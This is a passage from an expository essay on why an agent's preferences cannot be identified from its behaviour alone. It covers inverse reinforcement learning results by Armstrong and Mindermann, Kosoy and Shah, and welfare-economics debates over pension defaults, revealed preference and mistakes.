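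Collecting more observations can't correct this, and neither can designing new environments, as Amin and Singh did with their mazes, because the two descriptions of the commuter agree on the probability of every action in every situation. Each new observation therefore adds zero bits to the difference between them.

Asking her what she wants would not by itself show which pair is correct. Her policy covers everything she would do, including what she would say, and both pairs predict the answer "I want to get there quickly". To use this answer as evidence, the analyst has to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want. That assumption is sensible, but it concerns how her wants relate to her behaviour, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

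### Is the plausible pair longer?

The results so far are theorems about c-reasonable languages. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that any pair people would accept as a fair account of somebody's goals and mistakes is substantially longer than the degenerate pairs. If so, preferring short descriptions would select against such a pair.

One of their three arguments is that a plausible account has to quantify every bias, which takes more detail than people expect. In one experiment by Ariely and co-authors, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The account must give the strength of this bias for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

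The second argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which a common pattern of answers violates expected utility theory. Their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A plausible account therefore seems to contain information about the person judging as well as the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched, without success, for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

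None of this quite establishes the conjecture. The shortest program for a person's behaviour is presumably enormous too, so showing that the plausible pair is complicated doesn't show that it is longer than that program. The same reasoning would also seem to count against simple laws in physics, since any history of the universe is compatible with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Yet physicists don't distrust simple laws for this reason.

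The best argument for the conjecture is that a plausible pair contains extra information. The pair determines both the person's behaviour and how far each action falls short of the best one for the person's goals. This shortfall is trivial in the degenerate pairs, since it is always zero in the first two and always as large as possible in the third. A program for the plausible pair must therefore be long enough to produce both the behaviour and a complicated list of shortfalls.

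How much longer the description becomes when it separates the goal from the planner depends on the shortest program for the behaviour. If that program already contains a goal and a planner, separating them takes few bits and the conjecture fails. If it simulates a developing brain and nothing in it corresponds to a goal, the description must also specify which parts count as wants and which as errors. The second case seems more likely to me for humans, but nobody has found the shortest program or proved a bound that would settle the question.

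Even if the conjecture is false, the plausible pair's negative remains within c bits of it.

### Two reasons to call

An example from poker shows how ordinary motives can lead to opposite utility functions. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is just one of the 990 possible pairs he could have. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, matching his bet so that they compare hands, or fold and give up the hand.

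She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she is almost certain to win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and expects to lose because she judges his hand by his confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other for this hand.

Both versions of Alice act sensibly given their beliefs, so more evidence could tell them apart. If Bob accidentally showed her a weak hand, the Alice who wants money would still call, while the Alice who wants him to win would fold. Watching more of her play would not rule out a third Alice, who wants to lose the money but consistently does whatever is worst for that aim.

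We might learn more from evidence about how Alice makes her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it exceeds one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing.

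The analyst now has to encode Alice's intermediate steps as well as her actions. An indifferent rule that contains only her policy leaves out those steps, so a description that includes the estimate from the cards may now be shorter overall. This is an improvement over using behaviour alone. However, the programs are easy to interpret only because their variables have names such as "cards" and "chance of winning", and neurons have no such labels. An analyst who finds a quantity in Alice's brain that rises with the strength of her hand still has to decide whether it represents a hope or a fear.

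In a discussion with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't without a function that maps a snapshot of the model to the associated beliefs, preferences and biases. That function would contain the assumptions that behaviour cannot supply, although they might be easier to state and test for brain states than for actions.

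### Kosoy's conjecture

Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness, g, excludes degenerate pairs in another way, by requiring the policy to be much more complex than the utility function it serves. The greedy pair fails because its utility function is about as long as the policy. The indifferent pair fails because every policy, including the simplest, does equally well when utility is always zero. The negative of the commuter's utility function also fails, because a short program that wandered around all day would produce longer journeys than she does.

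The measure can exclude the negative of a utility function only because it attributes to an agent goals that the agent achieves. This assumes that people are competent at getting what they want, which goes beyond a preference for short descriptions. Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who acts to minimise his own happiness. If his behaviour were complex enough to score at all, the measure would wrongly assign him the goal of being unhappy.

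Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions, and presented this as opposing Armstrong's thesis that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Suppose a policy scores at least g for each of two combinations of utility function and beliefs. According to the conjecture, if g is large enough, a policy that is optimal for the second combination will also be nearly optimal for the first. This holds however strictly we define "nearly", but how large g must be may depend on that definition and on the first combination.

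A reader objected that two different utility functions might share an optimal policy, so the conjecture wouldn't reveal which one the agent had. Kosoy replied that she didn't need to identify the utility function, only to find behaviour that served it. If the agent is already optimal, an observer can copy its behaviour. She hoped for results about agents that do as well as their limited computing power allows, so that an observer with more computing power could pursue the same goal better.

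She said in the same discussion that she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might work. So although her requirement rules out the known degenerate pairs, no theorem shows that the remaining candidates agree. It is also unclear whether people would score highly enough for a corrected version to apply to them.

### Learning the choice rule from several tasks

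If a person plans in the same way across many tasks, an analyst might learn the choice rule from some of them and use it to infer goals in others. This consistency alone doesn't get around the theorem, because someone who minimises −R in every task is just as consistent as someone who maximises R, and makes the same choices. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two additional assumptions. One was that the analyst knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and the other was that the person is close to optimal.

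They tested these assumptions on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal. Others saw only nearby rewards, gave in to temptation, planned around future temptation, overestimated the risk of slipping, or underestimated it. Each of the six types also had a noisy version that followed the logit rule. A neural network represented the choice rule, and each method learned from 8,000 examples of behaviour. For the first assumption, 7,000 of these came with known rewards.

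The researchers scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the available true reward the plan earned. They also measured how well each method predicted an agent's actions after the walls had moved.

| Choice rule | Reward earned, average over all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
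| Assumed to be logit | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned along with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned along with the rewards, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

In the last row, the method without the near-optimal start predicted actions better than any of the others, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The theorem would lead us to expect this, because a choice rule and a reward function can together fit behaviour very well even when both are wrong. An analyst who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore choose the one that is worst at inferring what the agent wants. Accuracy is low throughout partly because several actions are often equally good.

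Learning the rule did better on average than assuming a wrong one, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the rewards inferred from an optimal agent earned 98.1 per cent, and those inferred from each of the five biased agents without noise earned at least 87.5 per cent. The rewards inferred from an agent that was optimal apart from noise earned only 8.7 per cent. In these grids, being wrong about whether the agent was noisy was much worse than being wrong about which bias it had.

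All the agents were simulated, and the assumption of a single choice rule is less convincing for people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use task-specific rules of thumb. A student who always underestimates how long writing takes may estimate the length of her journey to work quite accurately.

Tasks with known goals can also help separate wants from beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour does not determine the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs together. But for a player serving in a game such as tennis, the analyst can reasonably set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the player's beliefs, the choice of serves then reveals those beliefs. The analyst still has to assume that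 the player is trying to win. If the player had taken a bribe to lose, the analyst would wrongly attribute the bad serves to mistaken beliefs about which serves work.

Knowing a person's bias can even help the analyst infer their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person would move away from the hole whatever the rewards were, and so reveal nothing about them. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward, showing the analyst which one is larger.

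### Normative assumptions

Normative assumptions specify which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone can't establish them. Examples are that people are close to optimal, that they tell the truth about what they want, and that a tennis player wants to win. People judge one another's preferences and errors all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. In economics, Kőszegi and Rabin have proposed using explicit assumptions about mistakes to recover preferences from choices.

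Banning the three degenerate pairs would take only a couple of bits, but it would not be enough, because there are many others like them. For example, one could use the indifferent pair on weekdays and the greedy pair at weekends. Combining pairs this way can divide the policy between the rule and the utility function in any proportion, so requiring the two to be about equally complex would not solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of only one is no better, since each degenerate pair already has one trivial half. An analyst who kept adding bans would end up specifying the plausible pair by hand. A useful normative assumption has to be a positive claim about people that carries over to new cases.

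The assumption also determines whether an advertisement has persuaded a customer or manipulated her. Suppose she sees an advertisement and buys something she would never have bought otherwise. She may be fully rational, with a utility function that values the product in exactly those circumstances. Or the advertisement may have overridden her usual choice rule and led her to buy something she doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts can fit her complete policy. On the second account, she suffers regret by the standard of her own utility function, which gives them a way to define manipulation. But the definition can be applied only after somebody has chosen which pair of choice rule and utility function to attribute to her.

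One way to make an assumption about mistakes precise is to attribute them to limited attention. Krishnamurthy considers an agent that chooses how carefully to observe its situation, with more informative observation reducing its utility, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. If an analyst observes the agent in at least two environments with different rewards, inequalities similar to Afriat's give a set of possible utility functions and attention penalties. The agent then makes an error when avoiding it is not worth the effort. This is plausible for a shopper who overlooks a small discount, but less so for the student, who had every reason to think carefully about her deadline.

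A more ambitious proposal treats many biases as good uses of a limited capacity to think in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require human goals to roughly match what evolution optimises for, and that they do not.

Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free choice rule, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They therefore ask which errors are tolerable. Assuming the wrong amount of logit noise is tolerable, but assuming the wrong discount factor may not be. They also cite work by Freedman and co-authors on analysts who are wrong about which options a person had. This mistake is sometimes catastrophic, as with the manager who took the top file from the pile.

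Another possibility is to assume less about the choice rule and accept a less detailed answer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like. A newcomer to a town, for example, might try its restaurants, each with an unknown value between 0 and 1. The paper's first assumption is only that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average loss per dinner, compared with always going to the best restaurant, shrinks towards zero.

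This weak assumption excludes the negative of her utility function, because someone who kept going to the worst restaurant would lose the same amount every night. It also makes her favourite easy to predict. Each evening, the analyst assigns 1 to the restaurant she chose the night before and 0 to all the others. The analyst's list of favourites is then her own list of dinners, one day late. If her losses over 1,000 dinners add up to at most 50, always following the analyst's latest guess would lose at most 51. The method is a version of the table of ones and zeros, and here it works well. (A utility function that is zero everywhere still fits, but in that case no recommendation can be wrong.)

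The analyst can't learn much more than this. Once the diner has settled on the Thai restaurant, she goes there every night, whether the Italian one is nearly as good or terrible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating the values themselves, there is some no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks towards zero. If the Thai restaurant closed, the analyst might not know where to send the diner instead.

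An analyst can infer more about a diner's utilities by assuming that she follows a logit rule with a known amount of noise, and that her estimates of the restaurants approach their true values. The analyst can then use how often she visits restaurants other than her favourite to work out how much she likes them, and can assign each a utility, up to the choice of a zero point. But this extra detail comes entirely from the assumption about her noise. If she goes to the Italian restaurant once a week because a friend likes it, the analyst will mistake the friend's taste for hers.

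## Consequences for prediction and welfare in economics

An analyst who mistakes a friend's taste for the diner's own will still predict the diner's dinners correctly while the friendship lasts. But someone who uses the same inferred utilities to buy the diner a restaurant voucher might choose badly.

Economists use utility functions both to predict choices and to assess welfare. For prediction, two functions that fit past choices equally well are interchangeable wherever they predict the same new choice. At prices (1,1), a shopkeeper has no reason to care whether the earlier buyer maximises ab or min(a + 2b, 2a + b), since the buyer chooses the same bundle either way. At prices (1,4), the two functions predict different bundles, and a careful economist would report both forecasts, even if one function is a few bits shorter.

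Judging welfare involves using the utility function to rank outcomes. Two descriptions that predict the same behaviour can therefore lead economists to recommend opposite policies, and observing more choices may never show which recommendation is better.

### One default, three explanations

Many employers enrol staff in a pension plan at a default contribution rate, which employees can change by filling in a form. Defaults can have large effects. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 per cent matching contribution would have.

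Suppose a firm with 200 employees offers two contribution rates, 0 and 6 per cent of pay. The default is 0 in the first year and 6 in the second, when the firm enrols everyone again. Sixty employees choose 6 both times, 40 choose 0 both times, and 100 keep whatever the default is, so participation rises from 30 to 80 per cent.

The 100 employees who stay with the default may like having it, perhaps because they enjoy doing what the firm suggests. They may be indifferent between the two rates, so that even the small trouble of filling in a form keeps them from switching. Or they may never have opened the letter.

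Under all three explanations, the analyst has to state how many employees are in each group and who they are, which takes about 304 bits, compared with 400 for a plain copy of the choices. The rest of the description takes only a few symbols, to state that utility is 1 for having the default, that utility falls by 1 with every form, or, for the unread letter, that the choice rule is to keep the default whatever the utility function. Which of these is shortest depends on whether the language has a symbol for a default, a form or an unread letter. Like the indifferent rule in the degenerate pairs, the rule for the unread letter does not depend on the utility function, but here it is a quite believable description of a person.

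To judge welfare under this last explanation, the analyst must also guess what the inattentive employees would want. Suppose all 100 inattentive employees are among the firm's 140 lower-paid employees. Of the other 40 in that group, 30 always chose 0 and 10 always chose 6. If the inattentive employees have the same mix of tastes, 75 would want 0 and 25 would want 6.

| Why 100 employees keep the default | Default of 0 | Default of 6 | No default, everyone must choose |
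|---|---|---|---|
| They like having it | No loss | No loss | 100 lose something they like |
| They avoid the trouble of a form | 60 forms | 40 forms | 200 forms |
| They didn't look | 25 at the wrong rate | 75 at the wrong rate | No loss |

If these employees like defaults, the firm can pick either rate as long as it picks one. If forms are the problem, a default of 6 is better than 0 because it leads to 20 fewer forms, and abolishing the default is the worst policy. If the employees didn't look, a default of 0 is better than 6, and abolishing the default is better still.

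Even if we knew that employees keep the default to avoid filling in a form, we could not yet say which default is better. The shortest description treats the 100 employees as indifferent between the rates, but their choices show only that the difference matters less to them than filling in a form. If each of them prefers 0 by more than a fifth of the trouble of a form, 0 becomes the better default.

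An analyst who can't tell which explanation is right could give them equal weight. Compared with a default of 6, a default of 0 means 20 more forms under one explanation and 50 fewer people at the wrong rate under another. So 0 is better if being at the wrong rate is at least two-fifths as bad as filling in a form, which seems likely for most people. But this calculation puts forms and wrong rates on a common scale, which the employees' choices don't provide.

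New evidence can help separate the explanations. If inattention is the reason, a reminder that everybody has to read should lead about 75 of the 100 to choose 0 and 25 to choose 6. If they like defaults, the reminder shouldn't change much. Blumenstock and colleagues ran a series of interventions in Afghanistan to separate explanations of a default effect. They concluded that it came largely from the mental effort of thinking through different savings scenarios and from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits.

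Present bias raises a separate welfare question. An employee may put off the form every month, yet each time want to have it done by the next month. Her choices reveal both wishes but do not determine which one the firm should respect.

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compare explanations in this way for a common type of American workplace pension. They consider four possible causes of the default effect: the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and anchoring, in which the default influences people's idea of a sensible rate. They calculate the best default using models with realistic parameter values, and vary which choices count as evidence about welfare, whether employees face a penalty for not choosing, and other features of the plan.

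The best default contribution rate, the size of the welfare effects and how much the choices left ambiguous all depended on the model. Bernheim and colleagues still found fairly robust grounds for two defaults, zero and the highest rate that the employer matches. An economist who kept only the model with the shortest description might have reported just one of them.

### Utility as a summary of choices

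One response to this ambiguity is to treat a utility function as only a representation of choices. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) take this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They hold that economics studies what people choose and that its models make no assumptions about the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them.

The identifiability results are only a small problem for someone who holds this view. If two functions imply the same choice in every possible situation, they are the same summary in different notation, and asking which is true is like asking whether a distance is really in miles or in kilometres. The view also suits forecasting, which is most of what economists do with utility functions.

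It is less helpful before all the choices have been observed. The three explanations of the default effect summarise the firm's two years of records equally well but give different forecasts of a reminder's effect, and the firm may have to decide whether to send one before it has any evidence about which forecast is right. Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that this is an ordinary prediction problem, which calls for more data on choices.

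They have less to offer a firm that wants to know which default is better for its staff. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a kind of welfare analysis that would suit their view, in which economists work out which institutions people would agree to and keep. The firm would then have to predict how its employees would vote on the default. But if 100 of them never opened the pension letter, those 100 may not vote either.

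A critic at Econlib (2006) objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to defining economics and psychology as fields that study completely different things. The critic accepts that results in such fields can't contradict each other, just as a new finding about cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because its theories have content that no choice procedure could reveal.

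Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, defends the more modest view that assigning preferences to somebody is just a shorthand way to describe her choices. He holds that an economist can accept this without accepting the more doubtful positivist doctrines that often accompany it. Minimum description length measures how much shorter the shorthand is than a full list of the choices. Several shorthands are equally short, but for Clarke's purposes this matters only if somebody treats one of them as a record of what is good for the person.

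### Welfare without a utility function

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, also regard utility functions as tools for organising and predicting choices. But they still want to judge welfare, and propose to do so directly from the choices.

They describe each choice situation by the available options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a circumstance, such as which option is the default, that may affect the person's choice but that someone choosing on their behalf would treat as irrelevant. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written xP\*y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. For 60 of the firm's employees, a rate of 6 is unambiguously chosen over 0, and for 40, 0 is unambiguously chosen over 6. The relation doesn't rank the two rates for the remaining 100.

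P\* cannot form a cycle if the person faces every finite set of options at some point. Suppose there were a cycle, with x_1P\*x_2, x_2P\*x_3, and so on back to x_1, and she were offered all of these options at once. Whichever she chose, the option before it in the cycle was also available, so by the definition of P\* she could not have chosen it.

The traveller who strikes out inferior hotels makes the same choices as in one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples. She takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, so her choices from pairs form a cycle. But she takes a when offered all three, so c is not unambiguously chosen over a, and this breaks the cycle. Hotel b is worse than a, and c is worse than b, but no hotel is unambiguously better than a.

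This verdict depends on what the traveller would choose from the full list of three hotels. An economist who has seen only the choices from pairs has to predict that choice, and Bernheim and Rangel expect her to use a model. Their method therefore avoids utility functions when it judges welfare but may need one to predict missing choices. If several models fit the observed choices but predict different missing ones, the ambiguity returns. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that the ambiguity is now about behaviour, so further observations can resolve it.

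They prove that P\* makes more comparisons than any other relation that never overrules a choice. But such a relation can't be used to identify mistakes, so they allow the analyst to exclude some choices. Suppose a man picks x when the options are described aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, his choice of x is the better guide. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. They define a mistake as a choice that someone makes while misperceiving the options and that conflicts with choices made under better conditions.

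An unread pension letter seems to meet this standard. If the employee has made no attentive choice about her pension, there is no sound choice to use instead. For people whose decisions are nearly all suspect, such as those with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. The guess that 75 of the inattentive employees would want 0 follows the same method, though an employer might hesitate to apply a method meant for severe dementia to people who didn't read a letter.

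They also consider ignoring isolated anomalies and judging welfare by the coherent part of a person's behaviour. They see a difficulty in this, because every choice is coherent by itself and the analyst needs some way to tell when a pattern is too narrow. Description length provides one, since a pattern is too narrow if stating it takes more bits than it saves. By that test, the ten exceptions to a + 2b in the example of 200 choices would mostly count as anomalies. But this shows only that describing the exceptions as separate preferences would be inefficient, and the shopper may still have meant every one of them.

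How the analyst treats anomalies makes little difference when they are small, as when a shopper occasionally confuses two similar bundles. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as a person's choices approach those of a utility maximiser, their welfare criterion approaches the standard one. This result is less reassuring when anomalies are large, as in a firm where half the staff follow the default.

The identifiability results are more of a problem when the analyst decides what counts as an option. If "6 per cent by default" and "6 per cent by filling in a form" are different options, the 100 employees are consistent in preferring defaults. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if somebody else made the choice, as the colour of a car would but having chosen the car oneself would not. They accept that other analysts may classify features differently, and argue that their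 framework at least shows what the analysts disagree about.

### Inferring mistakes and preferences together

Kőszegi and Rabin are more willing to overrule choices. They think economists can infer a person's mistakes and preferences from the same behaviour by adding assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute. They use bets to find out what the person believes. If her beliefs are wrong, they look for a general theory of the error and use it to interpret her other choices.

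The paper's main example is a woman called Fiona, who bets on a fair coin. Her utility for a sum of money is its square root, and after six heads in a row she puts the chance of tails at 0.55 because she thinks tails is due. Offered a choice between 100 for heads and 121 for tails, or 121 for heads and 101 for tails, she takes the first gamble because at those odds its expected utility is 10.55, against 10.48 for the second. At the true odds, the second gamble is better. After six tails in a row her bias reverses, and before any flips she has none.

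Suppose that after six heads she would also rather receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse. An economist who knows her error can conclude that she prefers blueberries. Kőszegi and Rabin say that if the economist instead attributed her bets to a taste for winning on tails, he could learn nothing from her choice of berries. They call the false-belief theory parsimonious and easy to apply in other contexts.

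Description length partly supports Kőszegi and Rabin. A false belief takes one statement and applies to every prize, whereas separate tastes for money on tails, blueberries on tails and so on would each need a clause. But one general clause could make every prize worth more to Fiona on tails by the ratio 0.55 to 0.45. She would then make the same bets as under the false belief, and neither description would be much longer than the other. The two descriptions differ over whether Fiona would be better off if somebody talked her out of her bets. The assumption that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands settles this question. Kőszegi and Rabin are right that few people would reject that assumption.

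In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin show that economists need such assumptions even if people never make mistakes. A person's utility may depend on the options she has as well as the one she chooses. Someone who shares whenever she can may be glad of the opportunity, or she may share to avoid feeling guilty and wish the opportunity had never arisen. Either way, she makes the same choice from each set of options. So any behaviour is consistent with any claim about which sets of options make a person better off.

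Kőszegi and Rabin also discuss models that reproduce the predictions of a theory of mistakes while treating the person as fully rational. Such a model can imply the same welfare conclusions or the opposite ones, depending on its assumptions about well-being. The problem resembles the impossibility theorem for unknown choice rules, but it arises even when the analyst knows that the person chooses the best option. The shortest description would leave out any effect of the available options on well-being, since including one saves no bits. This restores the traditional assumption that only the outcome matters, which Kőszegi and Rabin consider inadequate for cases such as guilt and temptation.

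Kőszegi and Rabin raise the most difficult case for their own approach. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but during labour she asks for anaesthetic. If she couldn't imagine how bad the pain would be, her later choice is better for her. But if she still wanted a natural birth and lacked the self-control to carry it through, it would have been better to hold her to her earlier choice. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that economists can look for other behaviour about which the two theories make different predictions, as they do with any competing theories.

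Kőszegi and Rabin openly rely on assumptions that choices can't confirm, so the identifiability results don't refute their approach. They argue that standard economics relies on such assumptions too, so an economist can only ask which ones are reasonable.

Manzini and Mariotti also favour basing welfare judgements on an explicit model of how people choose. In 2007 they showed which patterns of choice can result from eliminating options in stages, as the traveller does with hotels. An economist who knows the traveller's procedure can tell that she would take c over a whenever nothing had eliminated c, whereas P\* leaves these two hotels unranked. But the economist still can't tell from the procedure whether stars and price are a better guide to the traveller's welfare than her second, more complicated comparison.

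*A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people make mistakes because of cognitive limits, but not about options they have experienced. Under that assumption, observable choices can identify a preference relation for use in welfare analysis. The assumption is plausible for restaurants, which people can try repeatedly. It is less plausible for retirement saving, because most employees retire only once and by then can't change what they contributed.

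Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether there are any preferences to recover once an economist has removed people's mistakes. In their view, the usual approach assumes that inside each person is a rational agent with stable preferences that don't depend on context. If the 100 employees had read the letter carefully, perhaps 75 would have wanted a rate of 0. But perhaps many would have found, after thinking about it, that they had no firm view, and accepted whatever the letter proposed. This objection goes further than the identifiability results, which show that behaviour can't reveal the correct utility function but leave open whether one exists.

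### Beliefs, purposes and options

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman have long argued that a person's choices reveal their preferences only to someone who knows what that person believes and is trying to do. Hausman's best-known example is Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with Juliet. Sen describes a guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but, out of politeness, leaves it when there is only one. Someone who knew nothing about manners might think the guest was unsure whether he liked apples.

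The identifiability results strengthen this objection, because the woman with the umbrella could hold many different beliefs and, with suitable utilities, still make the same choices. The results also make it harder to know what to do next, since asking people about their beliefs and purposes would not by itself determine which beliefs and utilities they have, as the commuter example showed.

Dietrich and List (2012) conclude in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that economists should treat preferences and beliefs as real phenomena, like electrons in physics, even though nobody can observe them directly. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to unobservable things in general. But physicists can usually design an experiment to distinguish between conflicting theories about electrons, whereas no experiment on behaviour can distinguish a choice rule and utility function from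 their negatives. Someone who takes preferences to be mental facts therefore has to look for evidence in how people reach their decisions, as with the two programs for Alice's poker hand.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, thinks the argument from beliefs shows only that economists need to refer to mental states when they describe the options a person is choosing between. Romeo believed his options were to die or to live without Juliet, and his choice between them reveals a preference in the usual way. Similarly, the guest sees taking an apple and taking the last apple as different options. An economist can accept this limited appeal to the mind and still interpret preferences in terms of behaviour.

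The identifiability results don't contradict Thoma, since on a behavioural interpretation there is no further fact that the choices could fail to determine. But her defence depends heavily on how the economist describes the options. With enough freedom to distinguish between options, an economist can describe any behaviour as consistent, as the table of ones and zeros did. A description-length score penalises needless distinctions only if it counts the bits used to describe the options, but analysts usually treat the options as known.

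### Explanation by unification

Samuelson complained that explaining behaviour by utility was circular, and critics say the same of revealed preference. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) answers this objection and a second one, that a summary of choices is not a good explanation because it doesn't give causes. She argues that both objections assume a view of explanation that revealed-preference theorists should reject in favour of the unificationist view, on which a theory explains facts by showing that many of them follow from a few common patterns.

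This defence comes closest to minimum description length. Explaining one purchase of bread by a preference for bread unifies nothing, and it takes at least as many bits as recording the purchase. But the formula a + 2b accounts for most of the shopper's 200 choices and makes the record much shorter. The explanation isn't trivially circular, because she could have chosen in a way that no short formula would compress. The two ideas also share a weakness, since what counts as a single pattern or a single symbol depends on the language.

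The identifiability results allow more than one unifying explanation. A description on which the commuter loves long journeys and always takes her least favourite route unifies her trips as well as the sensible one, on which she prefers short journeys and takes her favourite route. A unificationist can accept both, since they imply the same trips. But accepting both doesn't help a planner who wants to know whether a faster road would make her better off.

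In *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024), Vredenburgh answers the objection about causes. She argues that behavioural preferences can give good explanations when different underlying states could produce the same preference, when nobody can separate the agent's contribution from the environment's, and when the environment is a significant cause.

The pension plan seems to be a good example. Whether they like defaults, dislike forms or ignore letters, 100 employees go along with the default, and the default is a large part of the cause. This lets the firm explain why participation rose from 30 to 80 per cent and predict that it will fall again if the default returns to 0. But to choose a default that benefits its employees, the firm has to find out why they go along with it.
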